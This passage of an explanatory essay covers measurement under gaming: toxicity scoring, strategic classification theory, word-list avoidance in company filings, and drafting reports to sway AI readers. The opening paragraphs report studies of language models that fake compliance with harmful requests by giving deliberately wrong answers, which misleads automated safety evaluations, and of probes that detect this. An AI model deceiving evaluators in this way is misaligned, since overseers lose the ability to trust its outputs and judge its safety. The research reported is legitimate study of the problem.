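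It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking, with arguments for each. Many models often chose to fake, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Because the prompt suggested faking, these results do not show how often models fake in normal conversations. However, the paper cites reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of responses that seemed to comply with a harmful request but were safe, and that caused errors in automated evaluations.

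To find out whether the mistakes were deliberate, the team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text. They tested the probes on mathematics problems, whose answers they could check. In larger models, the probes reliably separated correct answers from deliberately wrong ones. An outside auditor who receives only text cannot use this method and would have to ask an expert whether the instructions could work.

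### A toxicity score that changes without notice

The Perspective API, an online service that takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1, has been a common measure of toxicity in model outputs. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team to improve online discussions between people. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

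*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a paper on toxicity detection, summarises earlier findings that Perspective API's scores correlate only moderately with human judgement and depend too much on surface features such as swear words, which leads to many false positives. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) adds that the service scores each text without its context, so an insult between friends gets the same score as an identical insult to a stranger. The training labels also differ from Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity, so even a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would not quite measure what the definition describes.

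A toxicity score is also hard to interpret. It does not correspond to how severe a comment is or to how many annotators would call it toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object. Researchers who want a toxicity rate have to choose a cut-off, and the rate then depends on how many texts score just above or below it.

This becomes a serious problem when the scoring model changes. Jigsaw has sometimes updated the service without notice, and *Something Just Like TRuST* points out that this casts doubt on earlier findings. Suppose a team scored one language model in 2022 and found that 10% of its outputs were above 0.5, then scored its successor in 2024 and found 7%. The successor may be less toxic, or an update may have moved some texts from just above 0.5 to just below it. A third possible explanation is that the developer trained the successor to lower its Perspective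 score.

The team has to score the old outputs again with the current version of the measure to tell whether the language model or the measure changed. If the old outputs now also come out at 7%, the update to the measure accounts for the whole fall. This works only if someone kept the texts. If a paper published only average scores, later researchers cannot check them.

Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. After that date, researchers who saved their outputs can score them with a different classifier, but they cannot extend an existing series of Perspective scores to new models. A lower toxicity rate from the replacement might only mean that it is less sensitive to swearing than Perspective was.

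Until the end of December, a team can run the same texts through both Perspective and its replacement, have people label a sample, and see where the two measures disagree. It should do this separately for each language model it compares, since a replacement that matches Perspective on one model's outputs may not match it on another's. The comparison would connect the new scores only to the current version of Perspective, because it is too late to do the same for versions that Jigsaw has already replaced.

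## What theory predicts when the measured party knows the rule

Error rates from an old validation sample may stop holding once the measured party has a reason to fit its words to the measure. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

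The better-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to the newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*. Goodhart's own version is narrower and concerns a relationship between two things, such as an officer's apologies and how respectful he sounds. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that such a relationship can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Goodhart was not arguing against targets in general, as *goodhart as epistemologist* points out, and he later advised on the New Zealand law that introduced modern inflation targeting.

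In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it tracks. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's. If an employer rewards cashiers for each "thank you", the count may stop indicating friendly service, and the service may get worse because cashiers focus on the count.

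Neither law predicts how far a given measure will degrade. That depends on what it costs to game it.

### The auditor moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the problem as a game between two players called Jury and Contestant, who correspond to the auditor and the measured party. The auditor moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives every possible set of features x a tag of +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The measured party reads the rule and may change its features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Its payoff is:

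f(y) − c(x, y)

The measured party gains 2 when its label changes from −1 to +1, so it changes its features only if some accepted version would reduce its payoff by less than 2. The auditor wants the label it gives the changed features to match the true label of the original ones, and it can work out in advance how the measured party will respond to any rule.

"Strategic Classification" gives the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used it for admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 50 extra books to get a place. A published cut-off of 100 would admit everyone who started with 50 or more. A cut-off of 150 would admit exactly the families who started with at least 100, as the school wants, but those who started with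 100 to 149 would have to buy books that nobody will read.

No such adjustment makes a word list work if writers can easily substitute synonyms. Suppose a regulator flags filings with too many negative words, and an editor can remove all of them in an afternoon, at a cost of 0.05 on the same scale. Every company with bad news will then submit a text that passes, however strict the cut-off. The regulator does no better than if it ignored the words and gave every company the same tag.

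Some words are harder to drop than others, though. Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer who removes the link to malware from a message defeats the message's purpose. A company can describe a lawsuit in gentle terms, but it can hardly warn investors about the suit without mentioning it. Auditors can also discourage gaming, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the deterrent this literature has neglected. If the regulator in the example reads one filing in ten by hand, and a company caught disguising bad news faces a penalty worth 25, the expected cost of disguise rises from 0.05 to 2.55 and the company no longer gains from it.

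Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that is only locally optimal is also hard. The task becomes manageable when the cost of a change is the value of the new state minus the value of the old one, as with the books.

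The auditor must also know the costs. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when their cost estimates were only roughly right. But Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) prove in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that, for many kinds of cost, a small error in the estimate can make the rule practically useless in the worst case. The two results are compatible because the spam data need not be near the worst case, but an auditor has no guarantee that their own data will be far from it.

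### When a rule changes conduct and when it changes only wording

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that the standard model assumes the truth stays the same when the features change. That assumption holds for a word such as "restatement", which only describes the conduct, but not for an exam, where a student who works to raise her mark may also learn the subject.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan study which kinds of effort a rule can encourage. The measured party divides its effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features. If shifting effort from the intended activity to another would improve those features, no rule based on them will get the measured party to do what the evaluator wants.

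Suppose a cashier can spend a minute either serving a customer attentively, saying "thank you" twice, or muttering it thirty times. However much the employer pays per "thank you", muttering pays better. Suppose the employer also counts thanks from customers, and an attentive minute earns one while a minute of muttering earns none. If a customer's "thank you" is worth thirty points and a cashier's is worth one, attentive service scores 32 and muttering scores 30. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that if any reasonable rule can draw out the intended effort, some weighted sum like this one can too. But the employer still has to anticipate everything a cashier might do, because one who pesters customers for thanks would game the new score too.

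A good fit to past data is not enough to choose the weights. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. A police department cannot tell from a correlation between apologies and ratings of respect, like the one in the Oakland data, whether rewarding apologies would get drivers better treatment.

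### Unequal skill at gaming

Gaming does not always make a score less informative. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, assume that each extra change to a person's behaviour costs more than the last. If a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and c measures how hard that behaviour is to change, a person moves from a natural level x to:

x + β/c

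If c is the same for everyone, everyone moves by the same amount. An auditor who expects the shift can subtract it and predict as well as before, although people may have spent a lot of effort on gaming.

Gaming a measure makes it misleading when some people are better at gaming than others. Suppose company A's draft report has 40 negative words and company B's has 30, because A's year was worse. A has better editors and removes 20, while B removes 6. The published reports contain 20 and 24, so B appears to have had the worse year. The auditor cannot tell whether a low count reflects a good year or skilled editing, a problem Frankel and Kartik call muddling.

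Their remedy is to rely less on the data. If the regulator halves what a low count is worth to a company, the formula above implies that each company makes half as many changes. A removes 10 words and B removes 3, which leaves 30 and 27 and restores the correct order. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker should commit to underusing data that people can manipulate. Without that commitment, the regulator will be tempted to put more weight on the words once they track bad news again, and companies that expect this will go back to editing.

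Unequal skill can also help the auditor. If considerate officers pick up reassuring phrases more easily than contemptuous officers do, publishing the list will widen the gap between their scores. Björkegren and colleagues find the same effect in simulations where the people the auditor wants to select can most easily change the measured behaviour.

### A halving that never happened

Avoidance and stuffing distort a measured rate in different ways. Suppose a city government uses a lexicon to find dismissive replies to residents' complaints. Of 10,000 replies, 1,000 are dismissive, a true rate of 10%. The lexicon has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.02, so it flags 800 dismissive replies and 180 others. The measured rate is 9.8%, and the usual correction for these error rates recovers the true rate of 10%.

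The city then publishes the list. Staff stop using the listed phrases but dismiss just as many complaints, and recall falls to 0.40. The lexicon now flags 400 dismissive replies and the same 180 others, for a measured rate of 5.8%. If the city corrects this with the old recall, it gets:

(0.058 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.049

The city would report that dismissive replies had fallen by about half, from 10% to 4.9%, although nothing had changed for residents. With the new recall, the denominator is 0.40 − 0.02 and the estimate is 10% again.

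The city cannot tell from the score which recall is right. If staff had really cut dismissive replies to 4.9% and the lexicon still caught 80% of them, the measured rate would also have been 5.8%. The city needs a fresh validation sample to tell the two cases apart.

Stuffing speech or text with the phrases a measure counts raises the false positive rate. Suppose half of a shop's customers get attentive service, and software that listens for polite phrases tags 80% of those encounters and 10% of the rest. The measured rate is 45%. After the shop announces a bonus, inattentive staff start reciting the phrases, and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 60%. The measured rate climbs to 70%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimate of 86%, although still only half of customers get attentive service.

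| | True rate | Recall | False positive rate | Measured rate | Corrected with old error rates | Corrected with new error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive replies, before | 10% | 0.80 | 0.02 | 9.8% | 10% | – |
| Dismissive replies, after avoidance | 10% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5.8% | 4.9% | 10% |
| Attentive service, before | 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 45% | 50% | – |
| Attentive service, after stuffing | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 70% | 86% | 50% |

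Even with the right error rates, the corrected figure becomes less reliable. The shop now divides by 0.20 instead of 0.70, so a one-point error in the measured rate moves the estimate by five points, up from about 1.4. If all staff recite the phrases to every customer, recall and the false positive rate both reach 1, so the denominator is zero and the score carries no information about service.

These figures are invented, and theory does not predict how far recall will fall in a real case. Company filings from before and after the finance word lists were published give some evidence on that.

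### Whether to keep the rule secret

The obvious defence is to keep the list secret. Staff who do not know which phrases count cannot easily avoid them, so the old error rates stay usable for longer. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, and observe that organisations often justify it by citing gaming, especially in credit scoring. Even partial secrecy could help. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of their study, note that people who dislike risk will put less effort into gaming a rule they are unsure about.

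But rules leak, and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a lender that used phone data to approve loans. A fraudster spent several months testing the lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A leak is especially damaging to an audit, because an auditor who thinks the list is still secret will keep correcting with the recall measured before the leak.

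Organisations therefore tend to combine secrecy with regular retraining, but retraining can also fail. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how badly it can fail, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next retraining raised it back to 4,200, and the error kept alternating between the two values. Each version looked accurate on the data it was trained on. A rule that allowed for gaming from the start had an error of about 7.

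Secrecy is also unfair to the people being measured, because they can't meet a standard they don't know about. If the auditor wants the words themselves, as when a department wants officers to explain each stop, hiding the rule defeats its purpose. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that people may misunderstand both the rule and what their efforts achieve, so they may change the wrong things.

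Someone who is wrongly flagged needs to see the rule to contest it. A mining company scored as negative for using the word "mine" could easily explain the mistake, but only if it knew the word was on the list. Outside researchers can also find such errors, as Loughran and McDonald did with the Harvard list. In some settings, the law limits secrecy too. For example, the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that make decisions about them.

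Publishing a rule might even make manipulable data more useful. Tan's *Price Discrimination With Manipulable Observables* models a seller who sets prices using data that buyers can alter at a cost. If the seller hides the prices, it can only sort buyers into coarse groups, but if it has to post them, every buyer pays a personalised price. This is a theoretical result about pricing, not auditing, but it undermines the assumption that hiding a rule always preserves information.

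Keeping the rule secret seems to delay gaming rather than prevent it. Secrecy is easiest to defend for words that only indicate misconduct and hardest to defend for words the auditor wants people to say.

### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a published rule can withstand gaming if its designers anticipate the gaming. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use, much as lending apps in Kenya do. Financial regulations prevented the team from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them.

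In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour, which showed their natural habits. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The team used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Payment affected the number of texts sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of gaming skill found gaming twice as easy as people at the 10th.

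The team then built two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours. They fitted the standard rules with LASSO, a common form of regression, on the assumption that people would carry on as before. For the robust rules, they predicted how people would respond to each possible rule and chose the one that would work best once people had responded. For predicting income, the standard rule took off about 0.4 cents per text sent and added 0.6 cents per call made. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the penalty on texts to about 0.1 cents, because people can easily change how many texts they send.

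In the final weeks, the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants were told only the target, while others also saw the formula and sliders that calculated what they would be paid. When people saw the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, but when they didn't, 61% went in the opposite direction, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be informative.

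Across all the targets, the standard rule's typical error was $3.78 when the rule was secret and $4.64 when participants knew it, an increase of 23%. The robust rule, which was designed to be published, had an error of $4.13 when participants knew it, 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. This design removed 59% of the increase in error (with a standard error of 19 points). For income alone, the difference between the two published rules could easily have been chance (p = 0.495).

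The choice of targets probably overstates the robust rule's advantage. In the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight say they favoured targets for which the two rules differed enough, a criterion not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select cases where gaming matters more. The predictions were also weak to begin with, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

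An auditor of language would have a harder job than the team in Nairobi. The robust rule moves weight from behaviours that are easy to change to ones that are hard to change, and phone use includes plenty of both. The team estimates that changing the average length of a person's calls by one second is about 100 million times as hard as changing the number of texts they send by one. Nearly every entry in a word list is as easy to change as the number of texts, so there may be few hard-to-change entries to move weight to. The experiment also doesn't cover measures that are meant to improve conduct, because making more calls didn't make anyone in Nairobi richer.

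## What changed after word lists became public

Loughran and McDonald published their finance word list in 2011, and made it long so that managers would find its words hard to avoid. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) examined 324,607 annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed between 2004 and 2016 to test whether managers avoided those words anyway.

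The study compares companies whose reports attract many automated readers with companies whose reports attract few. If managers write with software in mind, the first group should have dropped more of the listed words after 2011 than the second.

### Downloads as a stand-in for machine readers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, publishes company reports online and for many years also released logs of who downloaded them. The logs do not show whether a person or a program read the reports, so the team used machine downloads as a stand-in for machine reading. It counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day or if the logs marked it as a web crawler. By this definition, machines downloaded annual and quarterly reports about 360,000 times in 2003 and 165 million times in 2016, when they accounted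 for 78% of all downloads.

A company drafting a report can only guess who will download it, so the team used the average number of machine downloads the company's earlier reports had received over roughly the previous year. For the median report, this average was about 90. The team took the logarithm of the average, and on that scale an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, means roughly six times as many downloads.

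Two checks support using machine downloads as a stand-in for machine readership. The team traced the busiest addresses that belonged to large investors, and five of the top ten were hedge funds known for automated trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. Trading was also faster after reports with more expected machine downloads. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade in the right direction, judged by the price fifteen minutes after the release, came 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

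But the traced investors account for very little of the machine traffic. The twenty busiest made about 2.5 million machine downloads in thirteen years, while all machines made 165 million in 2016 alone. Most machine downloads therefore came from other parties or from addresses the team did not match to these investors. Managers also had only a rough idea of how much machines read their filings, because the SEC released its logs about six months late. They may have learned more from their investor relations staff.

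### Finance words against Harvard words

The study uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed. In an invented example, a company whose filings are heavily downloaded uses 170 listed words per 10,000 before 2011 and 155 afterwards, while one whose filings are rarely downloaded goes from 165 to 160. The first fell by 15 and the second by 5, so the study would attribute the difference of 10 to machine readers.

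With thousands of companies, a regression does the same job:

share of listed words = b₁ · (D × After) + b₂ · D + controls + company effect + year effect

D is the logarithm of expected machine downloads, and After is 1 for reports filed from 2012 onwards and 0 for those filed up to 2010, with 2011 left out. The company effect removes lasting differences in house style, and the year effect removes anything that changed every company's wording equally. The coefficient of interest, b₁, measures how much more the heavily downloaded companies changed. The controls include size, profitability and debt. Many reports lacked some of this information, so the regressions use only about 158,500 of them.

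The older Harvard list of negative words serves as the comparison because it had been available for years and did not change in 2011. If managers had simply started writing more positively, they should have used fewer words from that list too.

After 2011, one standard deviation more machine downloads went with a further fall of 9 to 11 finance-list negative words per 10,000, against an average of 163. Cao and colleagues put this fall at about 5% of the average. The share of negative words from the Harvard list did not fall, and it rose slightly when the study compared companies with their own earlier reports.

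The 2011 paper also listed legal words, words of uncertainty, and "modal" words that express weak confidence ("possibly", "could") or strong confidence ("always", "must"). Companies whose filings were heavily downloaded used fewer words from each of these lists. The changes below come from Cao and colleagues' within-company estimates, converted to words per 10,000.

| Word list | Average per 10,000 words | Extra change after 2011 per standard deviation of machine downloads | Change relative to average |
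|---|---|---|---|
| Finance list, negative | 163 | −9 | −5% |
| Harvard list, negative | 404 | +5 | +1% |
| Legal words | 97 | −10 | −10% |
| Words of uncertainty | 143 | −4 | −3% |
| Weak modal words | 52 | −6 | −12% |
| Strong modal words | 30 | −1 | −4% |

In a later draft, Cao and colleagues take the small rise in Harvard words as a hint that managers replaced words on the other list with synonyms on the Harvard list. That is possible, but most Harvard matches in company reports are words such as "tax" and "costs", so the count could also have risen because companies wrote more about tax.

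A full standard deviation in machine downloads is a very large gap between two similar companies in the same year, because much of the variation comes from the enormous growth in downloads over time. The year and the company's characteristics together explain about 92% of the variation, which leaves typical differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation. For a difference of that size, the extra fall is two or three words per 10,000, or less than 2% of the average.

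A one-standard-deviation difference in machine downloads changes the finance-list score by only 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. An investor who used the list to rank companies by pessimism would still have got much the same ranking. If all of this change came from companies avoiding listed words, the measure became somewhat less accurate but was still useful.

### The words that companies dropped

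Cao and colleagues also compared how often words on the finance list but not the Harvard list appeared in reports from 2004–2010 and from 2012–2016. The ten with the largest falls per report were "restructuring", "termination", "restatement", "declined", "correction", "misstatement", "terminated", "late", "alleged" and "omitted". Each appeared 0.15 to 0.35 fewer times per report, or about one fewer mention in every three to seven reports.

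The largest percentage falls were in "restatement", "declined", "misstatement", "closure", "late", "dismissed", "inquiry", "alleged", "omitted" and "restructuring", ranging from 10% to 35%. The ranking excludes words that were rare to begin with, because a word that appeared twice and then vanished would count as a 100% fall.

A fall in the use of "restatement" could mean that lawyers found a gentler term, or that fewer companies had accounts to correct. The word rankings don't distinguish between these explanations. They compare all reports before and after, regardless of how many machine readers a company had, and the earlier period includes the 2008 financial crisis, when companies had more closures and restructurings to report. Among hundreds of words, some will also have become rarer by chance. The ten largest falls illustrate what avoidance might look like, but the evidence for it comes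 from the regression.

### What else could explain the fall

The trends before 2011 rule out one of the alternative explanations for the regression result, that heavily downloaded companies had been steadily moving away from negative words for other reasons. Cao and colleagues split each year's reports into thirds by expected machine downloads and plotted the use of finance-list words relative to Harvard words. The top and bottom thirds moved together until about 2011 and then separated, with the top third falling further. If the shift had been steady, the gap should have been widening before then.

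Parallel trends cannot rule out another change at about the same time that affected the heavily downloaded companies more. These companies tend to be large, and the regression's control for size works only if size had the same influence on wording before and after 2011. If large companies recovered from the financial crisis faster than small ones, they would have had less bad news to report, and the difference could look like an effect of machine readers. The SEC also phased in a rule between 2009 and 2011 that made companies tag their financial statements for computers, so the word list was not the only change for machine readers.

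The Harvard comparison is limited evidence of avoidance, because most matches to the Harvard list are neutral business terms that companies use in good years and bad. Real good news would therefore lower the finance-list count and barely affect the Harvard count, which is close to the pattern the study treats as a sign of avoidance.

In the later draft, Cao and colleagues address this by controlling for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and they report that the result held. This is the most direct evidence that wording changed by more than the underlying news did, although the controls don't cover other kinds of bad news.

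The fall in strong modal words supports the same conclusion. It is hard to see why a good year would make a company write "must" and "always" less often, though it could explain fewer legal words and fewer expressions of doubt. But the 2011 paper listed strong modal words along with the others and linked them all to weaker share-price reactions. A general change in drafting style at large companies could still produce the same pattern.

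The differences between companies also match their incentives. In the later draft, companies about to raise outside money, which had more to gain from a good score, cut negative words more sharply. Companies in the quarter of industries with the highest predicted risk of lawsuits cut them less, presumably because playing down bad news can get a company sued. Neither pattern proves intent, but a manager weighing the benefits and risks of softer language would behave this way.

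The date of the event is also imprecise. Loughran and McDonald posted their paper online in 2009, and other researchers cited it only 10 times before 2011 but 243 times by 2013, so managers could have learned of it before or after 2011. Even before 2011, companies with more machine downloads used slightly fewer finance-list words than their own records would predict, though the relationship was much weaker than it was later.

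Researchers could run a sharper test using the list's history. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) records the year each word joined or left a category. If managers avoid words because they are on the list, a word should become rarer after it is added and not before, and words added in different years should decline in use at different times. Recovery from a single financial crisis could not easily produce that pattern.

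The most likely explanation is that companies whose filings were heavily downloaded softened their wording modestly, and that some of the measured fall reflects better news. Separating the two effects would require validation samples from before and after 2011.

The score may have become less useful. In the later draft, Cao and colleagues mention that negativity measured with the finance word list predicted share returns less well after 2011. Managers may have learned to hide bad news from the count. But signals that predict returns also often weaken once researchers publish them, and the team acknowledges this second explanation.

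### Cheerful voices and a newer classifier

Cao and colleagues extended the idea to speech, using 43,462 recordings from 2010 to 2016 of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts and investors. Open-source software scored each recording for valence, which is how positive a voice sounds, and arousal, which is how excited it sounds. Valence was 0.28 standard deviations higher when machine downloads were one standard deviation higher. The link between machine downloads and arousal was much weaker.

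This evidence is weaker than the word counts. It has no event comparable to the publication of the list, and no second measure for comparison, as the Harvard list was for the word counts. Managers may sound happier because business is good. The result held after the team controlled for how far earnings had beaten forecasts, but managers can have other reasons to be cheerful about the business. The study also uses downloads of written reports as a sign that software is analyzing the calls.

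Some executives prepare for such software. The later draft recounts a *Financial Times* story about Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund Man Group, who took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. He called it a "game of cat and mouse". One executive's account doesn't show how common the practice is.

The version that Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) published in *The Review of Financial Studies* adds a second event, Google's 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes account of word order and context within a sentence. Replacing a listed word with a synonym may barely change the score from a classifier built on such a model, because the sentence still means the same thing.

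By 2018 the SEC had stopped releasing its download logs, so the team needed other signs that machines were reading a company's filings. One was the share of the company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised jobs in AI. Another was the supply of people with information technology degrees in the states where the company's investors were based. Most investors chose their headquarters long before they used AI, so the second measure is less likely to reflect their opinion of a particular company's prospects.

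The later draft describes a test that used FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial documents, to label each sentence in the section of the annual report where managers discuss results. Between 2016 and 2019, leaving out 2018, the share of negative sentences fell more at companies with more AI-equipped investors.

This suggests that the first result was not peculiar to one word list, but the test has only one year of reports after the event. The paper that introduced FinBERT dates from 2020, after the sample ends, so managers could hardly have adjusted their sentences to the published classifier that later scored them. They could have tried their drafts on the original BERT or on other software. They may also have written more positively in general or had better news to report.

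### Negative words that became less negative

Managers can also keep a listed word and soften the words around it. "We recorded a loss" and "we quickly recovered from a small loss and expect strong growth" contain the same negative word, so a simple count scores them the same. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* (Zheng, Ng and colleagues, 2024) measured whether words on the finance list had come to appear in milder contexts.

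They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a long series of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar numbers. The team trained a separate model for each year and each of three kinds of text: annual reports from 1997 to 2018, financial news from the same years, and managers' answers to questions on earnings calls from 2003 to 2018. It then scored each listed word as follows:

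intensity = similarity to the centre of its own list − similarity to the centre of the opposite list

Suppose that in 1997 "loss" has a similarity of 0.6 to the centre of the negative words and 0.1 to the centre of the positive words. Its intensity is the difference, 0.5. If by 2018 the similarities are 0.5 and 0.3, its intensity has fallen to 0.2, even if companies use the word just as often.

In annual reports, the negative words lost intensity over time compared with the same words in news and on calls with analysts. The positive words showed no such difference. Zheng and colleagues see this as a sign of strategy, because managers have months to polish an annual report but must answer questions on a call immediately, and journalists have no reason to flatter the company.

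The researchers also found a change after 2011, but they found a similar one after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies disclose more about their risks and weaknesses. These tests replaced the yearly trend with a before-and-after comparison. If intensity had been falling steadily since 1997, the average would be lower after almost any date, so the 2011 result cannot show that the word list caused the fall.

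Negative words on both lists lost more intensity than words on the finance list alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that managers are especially careful with words that both lists mark as negative. This does not fit easily with the download study, where managers did not seem to avoid words on the Harvard list. Both findings could be true if managers kept using the shared words but softened them more, though neither study tests this directly.

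The share of negative words in annual reports rose by 85% between 1997 and 2018, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to growing fear of lawsuits. The text they measured includes the section on risk factors, which only about half of the reports have. Adding that section would raise the count of negative words even if a company's prospects had not changed. Cao and colleagues describe a general decline in negative words, but their graph covers a shorter period and shows negative words from the finance list relative to those from the Harvard list.

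The rise is consistent with the download study, which compares companies with one another within the same years. A company can use more negative words than it did in 1997 and still use fewer than it would have without machine readers. An auditor therefore cannot test for avoidance by checking whether the overall count fell.

Sentences containing both a positive and a negative listed word also became more common, by 103%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that managers use positive words to obscure bad news, but much of the increase could follow from the larger number of negative words. If negative words become 85% more common and nothing else changes, mixed sentences should become up to 85% more common too, leaving an unexplained increase of perhaps a tenth.

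Companies now use the words differently, but the study cannot show how much of the change was deliberate. Companies may be gaming the list, or their usage may have drifted as lawyers added standard warnings about things that might go wrong. Either way, the list is less precise, because a match is now weaker evidence of bad news.

Zheng and colleagues found that negative words with high intensity were still associated with lower share returns, lower future earnings and more accounting fraud, while those with low intensity had no reliable link to any of the three. An increase of one standard deviation in high-intensity words was associated with about 20% higher odds of fraud. An auditor could therefore recover some of the list's value by regularly checking how companies use each word and dropping those that no longer predict these outcomes.

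Comparing two statements about the same results may reveal more than scoring either one alone. *Mixed Messages* (Tabatabaei, 2025) compared the tone of companies' earnings press releases with the tone of their earnings calls. When the two did not match, share prices tended to drift down over roughly the next two months, insiders sold more shares in the following week, and profitability and revenue growth later worsened. Poorly performing companies were more likely to send mixed messages. The study gives a case in which wording diverged from substance and later events revealed the difference, though it is not about machine readers.

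### Writing for language models

The download data end in 2016, when investors' software mostly counted words or used fairly simple classifiers. Investors now ask chatbots to summarise a report or compare it with last year's. *Risk.net*'s *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?* describes this as the latest stage in a long contest, with investors adopting large language models after executives had learned to score well on older tools.

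According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies now draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. The article does not say how many companies do this or how well it works. It describes a class exercise, run by University of Chicago professor Bradford Levy, that shows one way to do it. Students reorder the paragraphs of a company's annual report, without rewriting them, to get a more favourable response from a language model. Other students then try to undo the bias.

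Reordering a report can change the score a language model gives it, because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. A word count would score both versions the same, since they contain the same words. A language model may therefore be easier to game than a word count by reordering text, though it may be harder to game with synonyms. An investor who reads the whole report learns the same facts from either version.

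Other changes made for AI readers also help people. The law firm Cooley's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* advises companies to replace "We expect growth to continue" with a specific range and the reason for it. A company that does this gives investors a forecast they can later check, so the substance changes along with the wording. Cooley also tells companies to avoid robotic scripts on calls, because investors use AI to look for evasiveness. These are lawyers' recommendations, and companies may not follow them.

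File format can also matter. *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting*, by the Austrian university USTP, a German business school and an online agency, found that companies with annual reports in HTML appeared in ChatGPT's answers three times as often as companies that relied on PDFs, and that the answers were more accurate when the source was HTML. Companies that publish in HTML may differ in other ways, such as size or fame, so changing the format might not triple a company's mentions. Making a report easier for software to read correctly reduces the measure's errors, so it is not gaming. Cao and colleagues also found that companies whose reports were heavily downloaded laid out their tables and numbers in ways that software could read more easily, which they regard as harmless or even welcome.

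Companies also use language models to write, which can change a tone score even if no one intends it to. *More Than Human* used language models to detect AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that it was increasingly common and more positive than the other language in the calls. If the models tend to write cheerfully, this is drift rather than gaming. The study also found that managers with stronger reasons to mislead the market relied less on AI-generated text, the opposite of what one would expect if they were using it to game investors' software. However, the detector could mistake polished, upbeat corporate prose for machine writing, which would make AI-generated language look more positive than it is.

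## Field trials on police officers and service workers

Cao and colleagues had to compare companies that differed in more than whether machines read their filings, because nobody had assigned that at random. Researchers who study police can randomly assign which officers see a score. Several have done so with Truleo, a commercial program that analyses the audio from officers' body-worn cameras.

Departments buy such programs because they cannot watch most of their footage. In Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, the criminologist Michael White says people often review less than 5% of it.

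### What Truleo tags and what officers see

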